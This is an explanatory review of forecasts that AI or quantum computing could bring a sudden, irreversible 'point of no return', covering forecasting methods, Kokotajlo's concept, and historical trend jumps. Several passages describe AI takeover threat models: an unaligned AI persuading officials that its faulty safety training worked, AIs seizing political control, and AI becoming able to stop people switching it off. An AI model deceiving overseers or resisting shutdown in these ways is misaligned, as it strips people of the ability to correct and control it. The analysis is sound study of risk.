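# Will AI or quantum computing bring a sudden point of no return for civilisation? Forecasts, criteria and methods

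## What does the question ask?

Some researchers and writers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to transform civilisation quickly and irreversibly. A few expect something similar of quantum computers, which use the physics of atoms and other very small systems to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. These computers could one day break the encryption that now protects bank transfers, state secrets and private messages. People who hold these views often speak of a "point of no return", the time after which no available action can bring the chance of an acceptable outcome back above some chosen level. People have tried to predict when machines will abruptly change the course of history since at least the 1960s, and they now use surveys, betting markets and mathematical models of progress.

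The phrase "sudden point of no return" combines two claims, that the change would come suddenly and that nobody could reverse it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, but people have treated them as one claim for decades, often under the name "singularity".

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Accounts of how the word came to describe history usually start with the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, but the evidence that he used it is second-hand. In the 1958 memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, he wrote,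 human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not date the conversation, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines.

Those came from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge thought it might arise in computers, in large networks, in close links between people and machines, or through biological improvement of the human mind. Once an intelligence greater than ours drove progress, he argued, progress would speed up and produce still greater intelligences. He took the core of this argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who had made it in the 1960s. He chose the word "singularity" because he thought every existing model of the world would fail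 at that point. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He expected the change to be fast and final. It might come "in the blink of an eye", and it would run "beyond any hope of control".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a mass readership in 2005 with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and described the singularity as a period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil got these dates by extending exponential curves, above all the curve of computing power per dollar. A discontinuity is a jump in some measure far beyond what its earlier trend predicted. The change Kurzweil described would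 feel very fast to anyone living through it, but it would not be a discontinuity because it would follow the existing curves.

### Suddenness and irreversibility

How sudden a change is depends on how much changes, how quickly, and how far ahead anyone could have seen it coming. It is irreversible or not depending on what people can still do afterwards. Historical examples include both sudden and gradual changes that could be reversed, and both kinds that could not.

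Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. By August 1521 Spanish soldiers, a far larger force of Indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic had brought down the Aztec Empire, and it never recovered. That change was sudden and irreversible. The collapse of air travel in 2020 was even more abrupt, but it did not last. Airline traffic that April was more than 90% lower than a year earlier, and by 2024 it had passed its pre-pandemic peak.

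Farming, by contrast, spread over thousands of years, too slowly for most people to notice any break, but it was still irreversible. Once fields fed many times more people than hunting and gathering could support, going back would have meant mass starvation. Each farming region must have passed a point of no return, though nobody could have identified the year. The ozone layer also thinned slowly, as refrigerants and spray-can gases built up in the atmosphere over decades, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out and the layer is gradually recovering.

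The distinction matters in practice because suddenness determines how much warning people get and irreversibility determines how serious a mistake is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, yearly assessments of AI will come too late to inform decisions. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and the human authors directed and checked it. The annual International AI Safety Report already needed two interim updates in 2025 because the technology had moved on. The argument about yearly assessments concerns speed alone, and it would hold even if people could later repair every consequence. An irreversible change can also be slow. Power might drift towards a few companies or governments over several decades, in full view, and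 still end in lock-in, a state in which some values, institutions or holders of power become able to persist indefinitely.

### What a forecast is

A forecast of this kind is usually a probability distribution rather than a single date. It gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. For example, a forecaster might give some milestone in AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, a 50% chance by 2040, a 75% chance by 2070 and a 10% chance of never arriving. The median is 2040, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The quartiles are 2032 and 2070, and half of the probability lies between them. Headlines usually give only the median, which hides that this forecaster would be equally unsurprised if the milestone arrived in 2031 or 2075. If a forecaster thinks the event will more likely than not never happen, the forecast has no median date.

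Vinge's forecast shows why numerical probabilities are useful. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't say whether he gave the years outside that range a 5% chance or a 30% chance, so nobody can judge afterwards how good the forecast was.

Quartiles can also measure disagreement within a group instead of one person's uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward.) A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI solved such a problem in 2026. That outcome favours a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30% by a factor of 2.7. But events with a 30% chance are common, and it takes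 many settled questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

Researchers can ask forecasters for dates ("When, if ever, will this happen?") or for the probability of the same event by a fixed date ("Will this happen by 2040?"). A perfectly consistent person would draw both answers from one probability distribution, but real respondents are less consistent. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing while keeping the definition constant can move survey estimates by ten to fifteen years. Two published medians may therefore differ by a decade without any difference of opinion.

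A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Someone might put human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, but at only 30% if governments capped the computing power that companies may use to train it. Forecasts of irreversible harm nearly always contain a conditional step, because the chance that a technology arrives *and* does lasting damage is the product of two numbers:

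P(arrival and damage) = P(arrival) × P(damage, given arrival)

Two people can both put the chance of lasting damage at 5% and still disagree about nearly everything behind that figure, including what to do. One may think arrival is 50% likely and lasting damage 10% likely after that, while the other thinks arrival is 10% likely and lasting damage 50% likely. For a related reason, Sarma and colleagues want more conditional questions. An official given only a 20% forecast learns very little about whether a given policy would raise or lower it.

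The forecasts come from several kinds of source. Expert surveys collect answers from people who work on the technology or study it. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on short-range questions. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event occurs, so a contract that pays one dollar and trades at 40 cents implies a chance of roughly 40%. Model-based forecasts use measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI, to calculate when they will cross some threshold. Nobody can score a forecast without a resolution, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened.

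### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

For AI, the hard part of writing such a rule is choosing the event. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, but exact definitions differ. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, scored 57% on their scale. Other forecasters have raised the standard from the typical worker to the best human professionals in each field.

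Superintelligence is further along the same scale and means AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often take this to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%, which would double the world's output in under three years.

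One person can therefore give three different dates without contradiction, say 2030 for AGI, 2034 for superintelligence and 2045 for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues explain such gaps by distinguishing when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in ordinary products and workplaces and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects, which can come much later. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. The delay may be shorter for AI, because software spreads over existing networks and a sufficiently capable system might help to speed up its own adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The three dates could also fall in a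 different order. AI that falls short of AGI in several respects could still transform the economy, and superintelligence could exist in a laboratory before it had any effect on growth statistics.

Some of the spread between dates, however, comes from wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, it is hard to see why machines that do every task better would need another 69 years to do every job. More likely, respondents pictured different things when they read the two phrases. Wording also affects prediction markets. Their organisers need criteria concrete enough to settle a bet, which narrows the target, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes market dates earlier than survey dates.

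### AI and quantum computers in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result is stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.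 In software, the evaluation group METR estimated in December 2025 that the best Claude model of the time had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The leading models of December 2026 often finish jobs that would take such a person a day or more. Both fields suit AI unusually well because a computer can check much of the work, so success in them does not establish the breadth that definitions of AGI require.

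Errors still limit quantum computers. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the largest calculations that leading machines can complete reliably. They found that these calculations must grow about 100,000-fold before the machines can solve recognised useful problems.

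## What would count as a point of no return?

Most AI timelines forecast when AI will gain a particular capability. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, proposed forecasting the day when people who want to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their ability to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, had career choices in mind. Suppose a student expects AI systems to seize political control of the world in fifteen years. There seems to be enough time for a six-year doctorate. But if events settle the outcome within five years, the student will graduate too late to change it, even though AI systems will not yet have taken control.

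Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a company has built an AI that outperforms people but has not yet released it. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and rivals who cannot be persuaded of the danger in time will soon build their own. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but it would already be too late to stop them. In the second, many weaker AIs spread through the economy. Their abilities grow faster than safety research does, and they make so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously. The second example unfolds slowly, so Kokotajlo's point of no return need not be sudden.

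Kokotajlo credited the same idea to Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Ord's example was climate change, whose effects lag so far behind emissions that people could make a catastrophe unavoidable long before it happened. He therefore wanted people to focus on "the time when you can do something about it". Kokotajlo later added that a nuclear war or a pandemic, like AI, could end the chance to act, and that someone choosing a career should take those risks into account too.

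### Economic growth as a warning sign

World economic output would be a convenient warning sign, because statisticians already measure it and many definitions of transformative AI refer to it. Some researchers also use it to judge how sudden the change is. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, suggested calling the change slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo replied in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) that the point of no return might come years before growth picks up.

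He argues that advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but that each would require its own set of abilities and follow them after its own delay. The two would coincide only if both the abilities and the delays happened to match.

He also gave reasons why growth might lag. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run cannot replace many workers, but it could plan strategy for a political faction. Companies need years to design products and build factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in only two. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. And instead of conquering anyone, an AI with harmful goals might only have to convince officials that its faulty safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as some respected people would probably already be saying.

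Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and he thinks it was fairly clear by then whose culture would dominate, although world growth did not really accelerate until about 1850. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Mughal and Qing empires still produced nearly half of the world's output in 1700, and few people in Delhi or Beijing would have thought the outcome was settled. Such a point is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy, and accepted that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. He gives no probabilities for his scenarios, so they don't show which order is more likely. They do show that growth figures can look ordinary even after a point of no return has passed.

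Growth can mislead about suddenness in the same way. Kokotajlo imagined a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly but too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. That would be a slow change by Christiano's measure. Kokotajlo preferred to ask what the period before the first possible point of no return would be like, such as whether smaller failures gave warning, whether people were alarmed, and whether many projects or only a few were in the lead.

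### Does influence end at a point?

A critic replying to *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that people have to prevent an event before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. If a one-kilogram ball is falling from a very tall tower, nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch it without knowing what there is to catch it with. Gravity adds 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can hold 19.6 units will work for the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong for the first four. Because the deadline depends on the net, it makes no sense to work out the deadline first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

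The critic also doubted that influence over anything as complicated as AI would end at an identifiable moment. In the critic's view, a pessimist should think that most of the opportunities have already been lost, some when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

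Kokotajlo had allowed in his original post that people might lose control gradually, and that the loss might have begun years ago. He now explained that he measured the loss against the influence people have today, so earlier losses do not count, and the point of no return comes when most of today's influence has gone. That works if influence drops sharply, but if it fades smoothly the date keeps moving. Suppose influence halves every three years and "most" means 80%. A forecast made in 2020 then puts the point of no return in 2027, and one made in 2026 puts it in 2033. It is always seven years away, although by 2033 people have only about 5% of the influence they had in 2020.

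Some systems have a definite point of no return. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of tipping points, separates a "breaking time" from a later point of no return. In its climate example, the breaking time comes when conditions can no longer sustain a stable warm period between ice ages, and the point of no return comes when the ocean reaches an irreversible deep freeze. In its biological example, a crashing population can in theory be rescued until the last organism dies. That puts the point of no return at the very end of the collapse, whereas Kokotajlo's falls before most people would notice anything wrong. Much of the difference arises because the biological example counts any rescue that is possible in theory, while a rescue that takes time to organise has to begin well before the last organism dies.

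In September 2022 Kokotajlo published a post entitled *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR is his abbreviation for "point of no return"). Other writers have since suggested replacing the single date with an estimate of how much of a person's influence over AI falls in each period. Suppose someone is considering a two-year degree, starting in January 2027, that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. If 40% of their potential influence falls in those two years, the degree is a mistake, because it raises the remaining 60% to only 84%. If 20% falls in those years, the remaining 80% rises to 112%, and they should enrol. The calculation does not require a point of no return and works just as well if influence fades smoothly. It can help one person plan, but a government cannot use it to judge whether civilisation can still change course.

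### Losing the will and losing the means

Another proposal splits the point of no return in two. At the "hard" point, AI systems become able to stop people from switching them off. At the "soft" point, people could still switch them off but will not, because armies, economies or even romantic relationships depend on them. Its proponents expect the soft point to come first and think it is roughly as difficult to recover from as the hard one. Kokotajlo's second and third examples are soft points.

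A small version of the problem arose in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so the attachment delayed the shutdown but did not prevent it. Switching to a newer chatbot is also far easier than giving up AI.

One objection is that political will can return. Voters who have lost their jobs to AI might elect a government that promises to stop it, or the leader of a major power might decide that superintelligence threatens the state and force other countries to negotiate. Defenders of the soft point answer that they mean a world in which AI and the companies behind it have so much power over institutions that no independent will to govern can form, which is more extreme than temporary political indifference.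 That is close to lock-in, and a vote against regulation in one year is poor evidence of it.

The soft point is therefore final only if the will to stop AI can't return while people still have the means. Suppose the soft point passes in 2029 and the hard point in 2034, with a 60% chance that the will returns in between. Passing the soft point then reduces the chance of stopping AI to 60%, which is a serious loss but not a final one. If the will would instead take twenty years to return, the soft point would be the real point of no return, because people would lose the means first.

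### Time until what?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed six things that people may have in mind when they give an AI timeline. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, distinguished the time until:

1. someone develops an AI system with particular capabilities;
2. AI has some particular effect on the physical world;
3. the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how events unfold;
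4. AI has taken over AI research and development, and people are effectively out of the loop;
5. AI systems are visibly in charge;
6. everyone is dead.

Mowshowitz's point of no return is stricter than Kokotajlo's. A president might still have the power to halt AI development years after campaigners had lost all hope of persuading anyone to use it. Kokotajlo's point would have passed, since the people trying to reduce the risk could no longer do much, but Mowshowitz's would not. The events on the list also don't have to happen in order. If propaganda tools ruined public debate early enough, the point of no return could come before AI had taken over any research. People might also hand research over to AI and still be able to take it back.

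Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably lose their ability to change course gradually rather than all at once, but still finds the term useful. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) defends vague concepts in general by describing hikers on a mountain whose top is above the clouds. They cannot say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they were right to pack ropes for it. Ord has AGI and superintelligence in mind, and adds that such concepts become much less useful as one nears what they describe. This drawback is greater for a point of no return, because people most need to recognise it when they are close.

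Vagueness also makes forecasts difficult to score. One threshold Ord uses is when AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals. A commenter objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had reached it. Ord accepted this but said he forecasts to learn the deadline for solving alignment or pausing development. If he instead asked a precise question, such as when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would need a second forecast to connect the answer to that deadline. The answer might also depend on an irrelevant detail, such as whether the law reserves the last 1% of those jobs for people. Forecasters have to choose between a question they can settle and the question they care about. A point of no return is especially hard to settle, because somebody would have to know what would have happened if people had acted differently.

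### A formal definition

A more exact definition has to state which outcomes are acceptable, whose actions count and how low the chance of success may fall. Call that lowest chance *p*, and let V(t) be the chance of an acceptable outcome under the best policy still available at time t:

V(t) = the largest value of P(acceptable outcome, given the policy), over all policies available at time t

Point of no return = the first time t at which V(t) < p

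A policy here is a plan for the whole future, which may include waiting and responding to news. "Available" must mean something narrower than "physically possible". As another reader of Kokotajlo's post remarked, somebody could in principle always type out the code of a safe superintelligence, so on the widest reading there is hardly ever a point of no return. A sensible reading covers only what a named group of people know how to do and have the power to do. This reading makes the ball and the net consistent with Kokotajlo's idea, because the net is now part of the definition.

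Under this definition, a civilisation that has passed the point of no return could still recover by luck. Suppose *p* is 67% and the best policy now gives a 50% chance of success. An unexpected discovery next year might bring the chance back above 67%. The probability of ever getting back to *p* is at most V(t)/p, which here is about 75%. If it were higher, the overall chance of success today would be more than 0.75 × 67%, or about 50%. If the best policy gave only a 1% chance, the limit would be 1.5%. Falling below a threshold of 67% therefore means that the odds are no longer good, and the situation becomes close to irreversible only when the best remaining chance is a small fraction of the threshold.

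### A worked example

Suppose a remedy, such as an international system for inspecting the data centres that train AI, takes three years to set up and must be working by the start of 2031. The point of no return is then the start of 2028, the latest time to begin, which is three years before anything visible happens.

Now add some invented probabilities. With the inspection system in place by 2031, the chance of an acceptable outcome is 90%. A weaker stopgap takes only one year to set up and gives a 60% chance. With neither, the chance is 20%. The best available chance is then 90% until 2028, 60% until 2030 and 20% after that, and the point of no return depends on the level chosen:

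| Lowest acceptable chance | Point of no return | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Already passed | Neither remedy is good enough |
| 80% | 2028 | Last chance to begin the inspection system |
| 50% | 2030 | Last chance to begin the stopgap |
| 10% | None | The chance is 20% even without a remedy |

The date also depends on how long the remedy takes. If engineers could build the inspection system in two years, the date in the 80% row would move to 2029. If negotiations stretched the work to five years, the date would move back to the start of 2026, which has already passed.

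Uncertainty about the deadline matters too. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the remedy must be working by 2029, a 50% chance that the deadline is 2031 and a 25% chance that it is 2034. An inspection system begun in 2028 would then have a 75% chance of being ready in time, and the overall chance of success would fall to 72.5% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20%). For at least an 80% chance of success with the inspection system alone, work would have to start by the beginning of 2026, even though the median deadline is still 2031. Setting up the stopgap at the same time as the inspection system would raise the overall chance to 82.5%, because the stopgap would be ready by 2029. Starting in 2028 would then be early enough again.

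### The same calculation for the climate

Climate scientists have done this with real data. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) asked by what year governments must act to have a 67% chance of keeping global warming below 2°C in 2100. They built a model of carbon dioxide and temperature that includes random variation, based on the results of larger climate simulations. For the 2°C target, they found that emissions from 2015 onwards could not exceed 424 billion tonnes of carbon.

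If the remedy is to raise the share of renewable energy by 2% a year, the point of no return is 2035, and at 5% a year it is 2045. If people also remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century, the date for the 2% policy moves to 2042. Such removal delays the point of no return by only six to ten years, according to Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action*. The chart in the European Geosciences Union's *The point of no return* also shows an outer limit, for a world that could stop all emissions instantly. That limit corresponds to the best policy in the formal definition, whereas each published date assumes one particular policy.

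The accepted level of risk matters at least as much as the policy. When Aengenheyster and colleagues reduced the acceptable risk of missing the 2°C target from 33% to 5%, the point of no return moved from 2035 to 2022. A cautious government and a more relaxed one could therefore agree on the physics in 2026 and still disagree about whether it was too late. For the stricter 1.5°C target, at the original 33% risk, it was already too late in 2018 for a policy of adding 2% a year, although large-scale carbon removal would have extended the deadline to 2026.

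These dates are only as reliable as the model, but the researchers could test how far they moved when the assumptions changed, and found a shift of a few years at most. They could do this because temperature in 2100 is a single number that physics connects to emissions. Nobody can do the same for AI yet, because there is no agreed measure of an acceptable future with AI and no tested model of how much a treaty, a pause or a new safety technique would improve the odds. Two people who put AI's point of no return in 2028 and 2040 may expect the same progress in AI and disagree only about which remedies would work, how long they would take or how much risk is tolerable.

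## Has technology or economic growth ever broken sharply from its trend?

If technologies have often jumped far ahead of their trends, a forecast that AI will do the same needs less evidence specific to AI. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for such jumps. Other researchers have looked for breaks in the growth of the whole world economy. Both kinds of research are about how suddenly change happens, and provide little evidence on whether people could undo it.

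### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the old rate. Its researchers collected successive records for some quantity, such as the height of the tallest building, and judged whether the records had been rising along a straight line or an exponential curve. They worked out the average rate of progress and compared each new record with it. For a straight-line trend the formula is:

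Jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ (old rate per year) − years since the old record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the years since the old record, because some progress was expected in that time anyway. So if a record goes unbroken for a century and the next one only brings progress back to the earlier trend, it doesn't count as a jump.

The temperature record for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, broke sharply from its trend in 1987. In 1911 physicists discovered the first superconductor, mercury, which works only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, an average rise of about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 physicists found that a ceramic called YBCO superconducts at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin equalled about 141 years of progress at the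 old rate but took only one year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts it as a jump of 140 years.

For an exponential trend, the researchers measured a jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous growth rate. If ships have been growing by 0.4% a year, a ship five times as big as any before it is about 400 years ahead of the trend.

The group called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years and "moderate" if it was worth between ten and a hundred. Many old records are sparse or erratic, so a new record can fall far from the best-guess trend line without being very surprising. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the group called those that did "robust".

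### Ten clear breaks

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covered 38 trends (37 by one count) in about 21 areas of technology. It lists 63 events that caused jumps of at least ten years' progress. Ten of these events were both large and robust.

| Event | Record | Jump in years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Taller pyramids within a century, then no new record until 1311 |
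| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 | Lost money carrying passengers |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting connection |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 | Little military value |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Regular passenger flights two decades later |
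| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Very heavy traffic |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | A change in war and diplomacy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Less than half an hour's warning of attack |
| YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Many more discoveries, few everyday uses |

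Several of these jumps happened when slow progress on one measure reached the level needed to compete on another. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the missile's jump was also predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already moving extremely fast. People could have foreseen the jump by comparing the progress of rockets with that of aircraft. People who track the right measurement can therefore have plenty of warning of such changes.

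Nuclear weapons and YBCO both depended on new physics. Chemists took about a thousand years to make explosives four times as powerful for their weight. The first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best chemical explosives. The bomb also needed a critical mass of material, below which a chain reaction dies out, and a programme that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, says physicists understood the possibility only when it was worth pursuing on a huge scale. If they had understood it a century earlier, smaller and weaker versions might have come first.

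Other jumps had more to do with what people wanted to build. The German army designed the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and it happened to fire shells 25 miles into the air. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun much earlier, but nobody had a reason to.

### How common are such jumps?

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in a typical year. These jumps made up only 1.4% of new records but about 14% of all the progress.

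The true proportions for technology in general are probably lower, because the researchers chose cases that people had suggested as likely jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had made a discontinuous advance, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the advances as "big", or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four large and robust jumps, or 8% of the list.

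A researcher from AI Impacts replied that a third might be too low, because the group had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies in depth and found large, robust jumps in three. If that proportion held for all 12 of the big advances, there would be four or five such jumps instead of four, which changes little. The researcher's more important objection was that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover hundreds of separate inventions, while others, such as condoms, cover very few. A broad field has many more chances to contain a jump. AI is also broad, and a jump in diagnosing cancer would have very different consequences from one in predicting what governments will do.

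For AI, Sempere raised his general estimate of the chance that a jump ever happens from about 10% to 30%. If one is going to happen, he put the chance at 2% a year, which together give about 5% in any given decade. He based the adjustment on his experience as a forecaster and said it was not principled, so the 50 technologies support only the original estimate of about 10%.

### The choice of curve and unit

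The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier records. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. AI Impacts used warships because it had no long series for other ships. But the warships had been growing faster and faster, and they fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date. For the warships, that date was in the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

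Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A fivefold jump in ship size was 400 years ahead of trend, but if chip performance normally doubles every two years, a chip that was suddenly five times as good would be less than five years ahead. To count as a large jump, it would have to be about a million billion times as good as the old one. Similarly, a secret AI project with 10,000 times the computing power of its rivals would have been less than four years ahead of a trend that OpenAI described in 2018. AI Impacts would not have counted this as even a moderate jump, but the project might have been impossible to catch.

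AI Impacts looked at only two measures of AI and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that even a four-year gain stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend. That trend covered only two years, so it is weak evidence either way.

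### A jump in a measurement may change little

The Paris Gun did not change most people's lives. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than two thousand years ahead of the previous trend, and New Yorkers celebrated it in the streets, but it took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words. A letter of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable soon stopped working.

Some inventions that transformed society hardly appear on the list. After printing was introduced, the doubling time of western Europe's book production fell from 104 years to 43. That made an enormous difference over the following centuries, but it was mainly a change of pace, and the researchers found no robust jump. They didn't find one when penicillin arrived either. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling, and an earlier drug had worked about as well for patients who could tolerate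 it.

One critic of this kind of research thought researchers should ask whether a change was discontinuous for the people it affected and for their ability to make decisions. The critic asked whether progress in ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs or to the Japanese under the Tokugawa shoguns. Western shipbuilders had introduced steam power over several decades. In Japan, which had shut out most foreigners for more than two centuries, the change arrived in July 1853 with four American warships, two of them steamers. The shogun's government signed a treaty the next year. An AI company might likewise make steady progress internally for years and then release a product that surprises everyone else.

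Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After YBCO, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace had not checked the pattern carefully, but if it is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress, which might well matter more to society than the jump itself.

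### Growth modes

World economic growth has sped up at least twice, when people took up farming and when they began to industrialise. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, credits the economist Robin Hanson with the first study of economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. In 2000 Hanson described history as a sequence of growth modes. Within each mode the economy grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays about the same. While everyone lived by hunting and gathering, the economy took roughly 230,000 years to double. Farming cut this to about 900 years, making growth about 250 times faster, and industry cut it to about 15 years, making growth about 60 times faster again.

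Hanson thought this was weak evidence for a third change within a century. If that change sped up growth as much as the earlier two did, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Nobody could predict such a change from the previous mode's growth rate, just as someone who knew only how fast farming societies grew could not have forecast industrial growth.

Two changes give little basis for generalising. Also, Hanson could fit the distant past closely partly because each new mode gave him more numbers to adjust. Enough exponentials can imitate almost any curve that bends upwards.

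### An economy that becomes infinite

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried a single rule for the whole of history. In its simplest form, without the random shocks that he added later, the rule is:

dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

Here y is the world's yearly output, dy/dt is how fast it is rising, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and the economy grows exponentially. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The solution, starting from output y₀ and growth rate g, is:

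y(t) = y₀ (1 − B g t)^(−1/B)

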